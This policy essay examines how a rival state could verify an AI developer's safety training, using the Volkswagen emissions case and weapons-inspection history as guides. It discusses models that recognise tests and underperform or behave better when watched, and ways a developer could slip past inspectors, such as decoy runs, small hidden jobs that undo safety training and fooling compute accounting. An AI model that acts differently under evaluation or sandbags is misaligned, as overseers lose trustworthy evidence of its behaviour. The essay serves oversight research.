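In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. The engineers put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly met the limit. The same two Volkswagens passed when they were tested on rollers at California's state laboratory.

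The engineers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to the software until September 2015. In the meantime, it offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve the problem. It confessed after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. A could stall in the same way if B found a discrepancy, and B, unlike the regulators, would have no approval to withhold.

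The engineers also had the advantage that anyone can get hold of a car and drive it, whereas B can't get hold of a model that A's developer uses only internally. To run the equivalent of a road test, B would need A's permission to sample the model's real work.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers built the test-recognising software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest host can show B an unrepresentative result. The experiment on o3 and Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, both covered earlier under access to a model's internals, suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test and often don't write the suspicion down.

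METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains why the written reasoning may reveal so little. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, partly because the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test may not be complex, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to do it by something like instinct, without written reasoning. METR therefore thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out distorted results in its alignment tests.

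METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. The second reason weakens as models become more capable. METR also recommended testing directly whether a model can tell a test from real use, preferably after training it to do well at that task.

OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations lists several things that distort results, including deliberate underperformance by models that show awareness of a test, and contamination, in which test questions or answers have ended up in the training data. Contamination is a particular danger for A and B, because a developer can train on any test the two states write down in advance. The states could agree on the subjects and the difficulty and let B's inspector bring new questions each time. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments where the developer can't observe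 the questions at all.

If A's developer ran the agreed tests honestly but the model recognised them as tests, A has complied, although the passing result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. A has cheated if its developer trained the model to recognise the tests. B probably couldn't tell which had happened from the model's answers alone.

The agreement could avoid the question of intent by requiring a model to behave similarly in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests during the test but only 80 of 100 comparable requests in ordinary use. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, and permission to release the model could lapse whether or not anyone had planned the gap. Finding enough comparable requests would be difficult, since dangerous ones should be rare in ordinary use.

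### What evaluators have taken on trust

METR's review of Anthropic's report also shows how outside evaluators dealt with possible deception in 2025, mostly by asking the company questions. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal relevant capabilities and that the company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, and got permission to privately interview staff who hadn't yet seen them. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

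Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that persistent questions can lead an honest host to correct its mistakes, but a dishonest host would have repeated its first answer.

METR acknowledged this weakness in October 2025. It said it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its review practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

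METR's work in 2026 went further but came with similar warnings. METR let any of the four companies in its February and March pilot withdraw silently before approving the release of their non-public information, and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. In June, METR (2026) warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. B can't base a treaty on A's good faith, so it needs evidence that would differ if A were lying.

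### Fingerprints and recomputed segments

An inspector can start by collecting cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of the data, code, settings and starting checkpoint, before the safety stage. The developer then can't swap those files unnoticed, but the commitments don't show that it used them. It could fingerprint 50,000 agreed examples and train the model on something else.

Recomputation can connect the files to the run. Researchers call versions of the idea "proof of learning" or "proof of training data", and it would work roughly like this:

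1. During the run, the training software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which data it used between one checkpoint and the next. Each interval is a segment.
2. The developer gives the inspector fingerprints of all the checkpoints and records.
3. Only then does the inspector choose some segments at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

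If the developer knew in advance which segments the inspector would choose, it could do those honestly and invent the rest. Picking the segments with dice would help, because two people throwing dice in the same room can each be confident that the other didn't choose the numbers.

Suppose the developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the segments, and the inspector recomputes *k* of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest segment. The probability that all of them do is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the probability of finding at least one false segment is

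1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. In a run of 10,000 segments, the inspector would have to repeat only 3% of the computation. (The formula treats each choice as independent. Choosing 300 different segments does very slightly better.)

Small falsifications are much harder to detect. If the developer has falsified ten of the 10,000 segments, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. If it has falsified a single segment, 300 checks have a 3% chance, and the inspector would have to repeat 95% of the run for a 95% chance of finding it.

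The calculation also assumes that a false segment always fails its check. But inspectors have to allow for rounding differences, and a careful cheat would try to stay within the tolerance. If only half of the false segments checked were to fail, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 78%. A stricter tolerance would catch more of them but also fail more honest segments. If one honest segment in 100 failed by accident, the inspector would expect three false alarms in 300 checks, as many failures as the cheat in the first example would produce.

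*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer may be able to fabricate a record of training it never did and still pass the check. It recommends further tests to detect this, including tests of whether someone has engineered the declared data or code to fool the check. It suggests that developers might have to submit two versions of their code, one that reviewers can examine and a faster one that the chips ran. Inspectors would check that the two give similar results.

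Even perfect recomputation checks only the training segments the developer declares. In a decoy run, all of those segments are reported accurately. If the developer trains the approved model for another ten hours after the last declared checkpoint, the declared segments are still accurate, so even 10,000 checks would find nothing.

### Matching declared work to total computation

A parallel run needs chips, so inspectors might detect it through compute accounting, which compares declared work with the chip-hours available. But no meter directly measures how much useful computation chips perform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines three workarounds. Inspectors could count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently, estimate the number of operations from electricity use, or check whether patterns of power and data traffic match the declared jobs.

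The site in the earlier example has 7.2 million chip-hours a month. B might assume that A's engineers get useful work out of 40% of the chips' theoretical capacity when they really get 45%. The engineers could then finish a month's declared work in 6.4 million chip-hours and use the other 800,000 for something secret, and the accounts would still balance. If B instead assumed 45% and the real figure was 40%, an honest developer would have 800,000 chip-hours that it couldn't explain.

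B could reduce the error by taking better measurements and combining the methods. It would also need to know that A had no undeclared chips, since the accounts cover only the sites A declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

Scher and Thiergart favour another way to prevent large secret runs, which would need no access to code. Inspectors would tightly limit how much data can flow into and out of each group of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text to and from users, but would be too slow for many such groups to train one large model together.

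### Trusted hardware and a shared data centre

As described earlier, A's own chips could in principle sign a record of which code and data they ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives many reasons for caution. It cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

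Separate monitoring devices are probably more practical for rivals. A and B could examine the design together, make the devices as simple as possible and attach them to existing chips. Some would record samples of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use. The devices would give less precise evidence than a signature from inside the chip, but neither state would have to trust the other's chip designers.

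Someone still has to analyse the recordings and recompute the segments without revealing A's secrets to B. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres, plus one data centre that both states have verified, which can run computations without revealing their inputs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a small facility of this kind might work. B supplies, guards and operates the computers. A controls the building around them, supervises B's operators, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals. A's weights and training records go in, and only a short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail". B knows the answer is accurate because the computers are its own, and A knows its secrets stayed inside because it watched every exit.

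No one has built such a facility for two rival states. A modest forerunner is a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The pilot used protected areas on Nvidia chips to keep both sides' information private. According to Brundage and colleagues, the software had so far run only on small systems that weren't in commercial service.

### Comparing the released model with the witnessed one

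B can detect a substituted checkpoint or a later alteration only by finding out which weights are in use. The inspector could visit randomly chosen machines, copy the weights into a sealed device and calculate their fingerprint on it. The inspector needs their own equipment because a server under A's control could display the approved fingerprint while running different weights.

B could also send the same questions to the witnessed model and the public service, and compare the answers. This is the closest equivalent to testing a Volkswagen's emissions on the road, and B wouldn't need permission. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a dishonest developer might recognise the questions by their content or internet address and arrange special answers. Testing the public service would also reveal nothing about a model that A keeps for itself.

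Sampling real use would be harder to cheat. The developer would commit to a log of the answers its service had given, and the inspector would then choose some at random. The shared data centre would run the witnessed weights on the original inputs to check whether the weights could have produced those answers. By the spot-check formula, if another model had written 1% of the logged answers, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

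This method needs a reliable way to reproduce a model's answers and strong protection for customers' data. The developer could also leave answers out of the log, so B would want its monitoring devices to keep an independent record of the traffic.

### Violations too small for the accounts

In the illustrative example from the discussion of job schedulers, the job that undid safety training took 5,000 chip-hours. A modest error in estimating efficiency could hide 800,000 chip-hours, enough for 160 such jobs. Accounting could therefore easily miss the most important job, the one that undoes safety training, even if it reliably catches a second full training run.

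*Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges this limit and covers only work on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Running 2,000 chips for two months uses about 2.9 million chip-hours, nearly 600 times as much as the illustrative job. For the same reason, the paper's scope includes checking that 90% of a model's training data meets a rule, but may not include checking that all of it does.

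Limits on connections between chips wouldn't prevent the job either. If the model fit on a group of 128 chips, they could do 5,000 chip-hours of work in about 39 hours without exchanging data with anything outside the group.

B should therefore put less effort into catching the secret training and more into controlling the model it produces. An altered model is of little use until someone runs it, and even an alteration that took little compute changes the model's fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a model's weights so that they can't leave a particular data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of encrypting every copy of the weights so that only monitored chips can use them. If either measure worked, A's engineers could still alter the model, but they couldn't run it unmonitored.

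Without that level of control, B's confidence depends on how widely A uses the altered model. Wide use is easier to detect, because a service with millions of users needs many chips and produces many answers to sample. A small government team with an altered copy needs few chips, and its use might never appear in the public service's logs. B would probably fear the government team more, even though these tools are worst at finding it.

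### What the tools need from people on site

Most of the tools need people in the building to install the sensors, check the seals and make sure no power cable or backup generator bypasses the meters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that B's inspectors read the devices' logs on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. A's staff would want to take apart a random sample of the devices to check that B hadn't hidden anything in them. Both states would also have to guard the shared data centre for as long as they relied on it.

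With the tools, an inspector could give much stronger testimony without seeing any more of the training itself. An inspector who chose the 300 segments, carried the sealed device to the server and stayed with the computer that repeated the training can say that A had no opportunity to tamper with those steps, whereas one who watched a loss graph can say only that the screen looked right.

Inspectors can also notice things that nobody designed a sensor to detect. They can ask why a rack isn't on the plan, or why a test moved to another building at the last minute. Interviews are most likely to help with large deceptions, because these need more accomplices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. A parallel project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Interviews are less likely to expose a small deception, and a handful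 of loyal engineers might be able to undo a safety stage over a weekend.

### How much assurance B needs

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The dates and costs they give are rough estimates from that time.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Ready | Cost |
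|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; use of the model plus some private information | Obvious dangers and safety failures | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
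| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced host | New evasion techniques; compromised chip supply chains | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

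At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one in service, which catches honest mix-ups and careless substitutions. They still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption isn't reasonable for A, though it may be for a company with customers and insurers to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may require AAL-4, which they describe as "treaty-grade".

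Their dates for the two highest levels depended on significant investment beginning soon, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Late 2027 now looks optimistic, because no reported arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI includes even the AAL-2 check. The cost estimate also looks low for two rival states. If every AI chip needed its own sensor, the states would have to build and install millions of devices before the first AAL-4 audit could begin.

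## How on-site inspectors fared against concealment in arms control

Several governments have deceived inspectors who were looking for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. No government has yet had the chance to deceive foreign inspectors at an AI developer, so these weapons cases are the best guide to how B's inspectors would fare if A tried to deceive them.

### Iraq's nuclear programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities twice a year. These were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992).

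Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Its programme went undetected for a decade, and most of the work was done in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself, according to Baute's *Timeline Iraq* (2004). Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames rules that had inspectors check only what a state declared. A British minister told Parliament in November 1991 that the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of the material it was checking (Hansard, 1991). The reports may well have been accurate, but readers could learn almost nothing from them about whether Iraq was building a bomb.

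After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site in the country. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found bombed buildings stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to have made transformers, the inspectors noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity. They photographed the halls without knowing what the halls were for. In an oral history published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, an inspector recalls that a veteran of the American bomb programme of the 1940s sorted the photographs into two piles, one showing where Iraq would have begun enriching uranium and the other where it would have finished.

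Reconnaissance photographs then showed that the Iraqis had dug up large discs as soon as the first team left. These were magnets for enriching uranium. A second team traced them to a military camp, but Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out for three days and the magnets disappeared. The next time, the team arrived at a camp without warning. While the guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first team arrived. In September, acting on intelligence, inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that described work on the bomb itself.

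Soon after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its IAEA-safeguarded reactor fuel, and it kept the programme secret until August 1995. The IAEA inspected only twice a year, so Iraq could have had months to use the fuel before the next count. Baute says inspections became far more effective after August 1994, when the IAEA stationed inspectors permanently in Baghdad and stopped announcing its visits.

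Inspectors left Iraq in 1998. In October 2002, the US intelligence estimate *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* reported that most analysts thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The inspectors returned that November, and by 7 March 2003 they had carried out 247 nuclear inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence of a revival. The search after the US-led invasion gave no reason to think they had missed one. Intelligence had been essential in 1991, but the 2002 estimate was wrong, and inspectors on the ground were better placed to correct it. Their findings didn't prevent the war, though, and a government that already suspected another country might also disbelieve a reassuring report about its AI training.

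### Iraq's biological weapons

Iraq hid its biological weapons for longer, even though inspectors visited the main factory. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, mostly at Al Hakam, which it described as an animal feed factory. It first denied ever having had an offensive biological programme, then claimed that ten people had done a little defensive research.

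In April 1994, a team of 21 UNSCOM inspectors visited 30 sites in Iraq. Their internal report concluded that Al Hakam couldn't be used to make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, that a vaccine plant at Daura wasn't capable of making them either, and that UNSCOM now knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological activities. These conclusions infuriated some of the team and UNSCOM's own analysts, according to former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan, whose account appears in Guthrie and Robinson's draft chronology, *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (2007). UNSCOM eventually found anthrax bacteria in two fermenters at the vaccine plant, according to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The 1994 team presumably assumed that Iraq would protect its workers as carefully as their own countries would.

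Purchasing records revealed more than the buildings did. In 1988 alone, an Iraqi state agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Iraq said the media were for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals normally use packs of 1 kg or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* gives these figures. UNMOVIC (2003), the commission that replaced UNSCOM, reports that former suppliers helped UNSCOM by telling it what Iraq had bought.

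UNSCOM also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis before it confronted the government in February 1995. Iraq denied everything until 1 July, when it admitted producing the agents but not putting them into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Nine days later Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted that it had put the agents into weapons. It then took inspectors to see containers of documents at Kamel's chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them, according to an interview published by PBS.

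Iraq admitted to production five weeks before Kamel's defection, which people often credit with exposing the programme. The inspectors deserve most of the credit for that admission, although it took them over four years to get it. In a paper summarised in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former UNSCOM inspector who helped to run the monitoring, argues that unannounced inspections were the most powerful tool and that resident teams greatly reinforced them. The resident team found 22 tonnes of unused growth media at monitored sites, which left another 20 tonnes for Iraq to explain.

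### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors visited the plant at Yongbyon where this had happened and wiped surfaces inside to collect traces of material for laboratories to analyse.

The laboratories could estimate when North Korea had separated the plutonium by measuring americium, an element that forms as one type of plutonium decays. Half of that plutonium decays in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample depends on how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in at least three different years. US satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had not declared.

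Within months, the IAEA had good evidence that North Korea had lied in its declaration. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Special inspections have remained rare. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only two minor exceptions to the IAEA's reluctance to use them in about 50 years, one of them in North Korea.

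### Soviet biological laboratories

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty provided for no inspections. Western governments had suspicions, especially after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

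Britain and the United States complained privately, and in January 1991 the Soviet government let their experts visit four sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head at the time, described after moving to the United States how Soviet officials had prepared the laboratories for the visit. The visitors still saw equipment for testing aerosols and more production capacity than defensive research seemed to need. A staff member at one institute let slip that it was working with smallpox.

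The hosts denied that the work was for weapons. The visitors left more convinced that it was, but they had known where to go and what to ask because of Pasechnik. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. The main military laboratories have never let in foreign inspectors.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the convention. All the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 have since been destroyed, according to an OPCW (2026) report. Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Arab world, points out that the OPCW had certified only what Syria had declared, though some people on social media took this to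 mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

By 2014, the OPCW's specialists had found gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. In 2016, its director-general complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". Syria used sarin again in 2017, in Khan Shaykhun. By October 2024, it had amended its declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. In February 2026, the OPCW still listed 19 of its 26 issues with the declaration as unresolved.

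Bashar al-Assad, whose government had made the declaration, fell in December 2024, and the new government offered to help. It arranged 32 visits for the inspectors and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. In June, Syria added a production facility and two storage facilities to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. In early November it identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

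The OPCW therefore knew within about a year that the declaration was wrong, but took more than twelve years to find these weapons. Even now, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that the declaration will ever be completely accurate.

### South Africa and the declared chemical stockpiles

South Africa is the best example of inspectors confirming that a host was telling the truth. In 1993 it announced that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The IAEA had regularly inspected three of the country's facilities during the programme, but the weapons work happened elsewhere. South Africa had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so hiding the work did not violate it.

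South Africa invited the IAEA to visit any place connected with its nuclear weapons programme, and granted every request to see others. The only exceptions were foreign suppliers and the military systems that would have carried the weapons. Kelley, an American weapons engineer then working for the IAEA, investigated the weapons in about 30 person-days of fieldwork. Colleagues spent hundreds more checking the uranium accounts. The overall picture was clear within six months, and as far as anyone could determine, everything South Africa had declared about the weapons was true.

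Kelley is assessing his own work here, but nothing has contradicted his assessment since. The inspectors managed this even though South Africa had already destroyed most of the weapons and records. When they unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at an explosives test site, they traced it to contamination in a workshop that had also handled ordinary uranium, whereas in Iraq a similar finding might have led to months of argument.

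The OPCW's monitoring of stockpile destruction is closest to the witnessing that B wants. While a destruction plant was operating, OPCW inspectors stayed there around the clock, counting munitions, taking samples and watching the process to the end. By July 2023, when the United States finished, eight countries had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared.

The inspectors' reports on this destruction seem to have been right, even when the country that declared the chemicals was lying about something else. An international operation coordinated by the OPCW destroyed the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. In March 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not part of that stockpile. Britain blamed Russia, which denies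 responsibility.

### What exposed the deceptions

| Case | What the host hid | Inspectors' access | What exposed the deception or confirmed the declaration | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Uranium enrichment and work on a bomb | Declared facilities until 1991, then any site | Intelligence photographs, surprise visits and seized documents | About ten years under the old rules, then eight weeks |
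| Iraq, biological | Production of agents and weapons | Any site | Import records, suppliers and interviews; a defection prompted the rest | Just over four years |
| North Korea | Earlier separation of plutonium | Declared facilities | Samples, supported by satellite photographs | Less than a year; amount never settled |
| Soviet Union | A large biological weapons programme | One visit to four sites | A defector, supported by the visit | More than 15 years |
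| Syria | Munitions, a production facility and stores | Declared sites, and others the government agreed to | Technical inconsistencies, then a new government's help | About a year to doubt the declaration, twelve to find the weapons |
| South Africa | Nothing significant after its 1993 announcement | Any site requested, with two agreed exceptions | Uranium accounts, interviews and surviving evidence | Six months for the overall picture |
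| Declared chemical stockpiles | Nothing known at the destruction plants | Continuous presence | Watching, counting and sampling | 1997 to 2023 |

Watching the host's work contributed much to verification only at the chemical destruction plants. In the five deceptions, the decisive evidence never came from an inspector watching the host carry out a declared procedure. The closest case was the Iraqi convoy, but there inspectors saw Iraq hiding its equipment.

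In three of the five cases (Iraq's biological programme, North Korea and the Soviet Union), at least some of the cheating took place at sites that inspectors visited. The inspectors' own work at those sites was decisive in North Korea and important in the case of Iraq's biological programme. In Syria and Iraq's nuclear programme, most of what inspectors needed to find was outside the declared facilities, although in Iraq it was sometimes in the next building.

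Five cases are too few to calculate meaningful percentages, and two of them come from the same country. Iraq had also just lost a war and accepted inspections that A would never allow. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that the commission's power to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections.

The table also leaves out deceptions that nobody has discovered. Most of the known ones came to light after a political upheaval or a defection. Iraq lost a war, Assad fell, and a senior Soviet scientist defected. Only North Korea's false declaration was exposed without either. A stable government with loyal scientists may therefore have fooled inspectors completely and be missing from the table.

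But the list also leaves out cheating that inspectors prevented. Governments may have hidden their work elsewhere because inspectors were at the declared sites. Iraq stopped some secret missile projects once UNSCOM's monitoring was running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away, according to UNMOVIC. If B's inspectors forced A to cheat somewhere less convenient, they would be of some use even if they never caught anyone.

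Inspection rules have also improved since the 1980s. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier systems that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. An agreement that let B's inspectors watch only the declared safety stage would have the same weakness.

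### What a secret training run leaves behind

North Korea couldn't remove every trace of plutonium from its plant, and inspectors could date what remained years later. If A's engineers ran a secret training job on Sunday, then deleted the files and overwrote the disks, an inspector who swabbed every chip in the building on Monday would find no comparable trace.

The usual reply is that training also needs chips, electricity and staff, and that it produces logs. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI training on large numbers of specialised chips would become no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control.

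This reply is convincing for a large secret programme. Chip purchases could expose an undeclared data centre, much as purchases of growth media exposed Al Hakam, and its electricity supply could reveal it, as the supply at Tarmiya almost did. But Iraq had bought nearly 200 times as much growth media as its hospitals used in a year, whereas the small job that undid safety training in the earlier example needed no new chips. Purchase records wouldn't show such a job, and electricity meters probably wouldn't either.

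AI chips also have many legitimate uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast them with sarin, which has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to establish a violation. Fermenters are a better comparison, since they can make vaccines or anthrax. The biological cases were among the slowest to expose, partly because inspectors could see the right equipment without knowing what it was for.

Logs are the AI equivalent of Iraq's documents, and in some ways they are better evidence. Iraqi officials might have written nothing down, whereas a training system records its activity automatically, often in several places. Engineers who deleted a job's main log might forget a storage bill, a monitoring alert or a message to a colleague. But they could also alter digital records without leaving the physical marks that changes to paper can leave, and A could plan for this before the inspectors arrived.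 Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting concealment if copies of the logs left A's control as the system produced them.

Staff could also defect, but the Soviet biological weapons programme gives B reason not to rely on this. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet nobody senior described it to Western governments until 1989. A weekend training job would involve only a handful of people, so there would be far fewer potential defectors.

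B would also need an answer much sooner than the arms inspectors did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. If B took four years to expose a violation, as UNSCOM did, A would probably have replaced the model several times. Inspectors exposed Iraq's enrichment programme in eight weeks, but only after a war and with reconnaissance photographs to guide them.

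Destroying records can also hurt a host that has stopped cheating. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons and the documents about them. It couldn't prove that the weapons were gone, and UNMOVIC concluded that a full accounting had become impossible. An honest developer that deleted old checkpoints to save space could likewise be unable to prove its claims about past training. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 1,000 checkpoints of two terabytes each would cost $40,000 a month, which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run. The saved checkpoints would help the developer answer questions about the runs it had declared, though they wouldn't reveal undeclared ones.

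## Inspector nationality, host vetoes and espionage

Iraqi officials sometimes stopped inspectors at the gate. Hosts can also reject particular inspectors in advance, which the main inspection treaties allow. They have a legitimate reason to want this power, because a foreign inspector could be a spy.

### Accepting and refusing inspectors

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires a state's consent to each inspector. The agency's director general sends the state the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. The state can also object at any time after that, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, for "appropriate action". An IAEA document from 1961 contains nearly the same rule.

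The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* is slightly stricter with hosts. The OPCW sends each state a list of proposed inspectors, and everyone on it counts as accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days. The state needn't give a reason, and it can also object later, but a later objection takes 30 days to come into force. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from that team. The state must also give inspectors visas valid for at least two years. If refusals leave the OPCW short of inspectors, its director-general can take the problem to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

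Under both systems, the remedy for repeated refusal is therefore political, and no inspector has a right to enter over the state's objection. A and B would have no such committee unless they created one. B could refuse A's inspectors in return, which would be quick but might end inspections on both sides.

A could also use the rules to stall. If B had to propose one person at a time and A rejected three in a row, each on the 30th day, B would have nobody on site for 90 days, long enough for an entire training run. Having a pool of inspectors accepted in advance, like the OPCW's, would mostly prevent this.

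### Iran and the IAEA

In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Grossi (2023) said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had by then removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts on uranium enrichment. He called the move unprecedented but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

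Iran's foreign ministry described its exclusion of IAEA inspectors as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* notes that the agency's Board took no action against Iran at its November meeting.

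Iran weakened the inspectorate without barring it entirely. A could do the same by accepting most of the inspectors on B's list and refusing the few who understand reinforcement learning code. B would notice the refusals, but its public might hear only that inspections were continuing.

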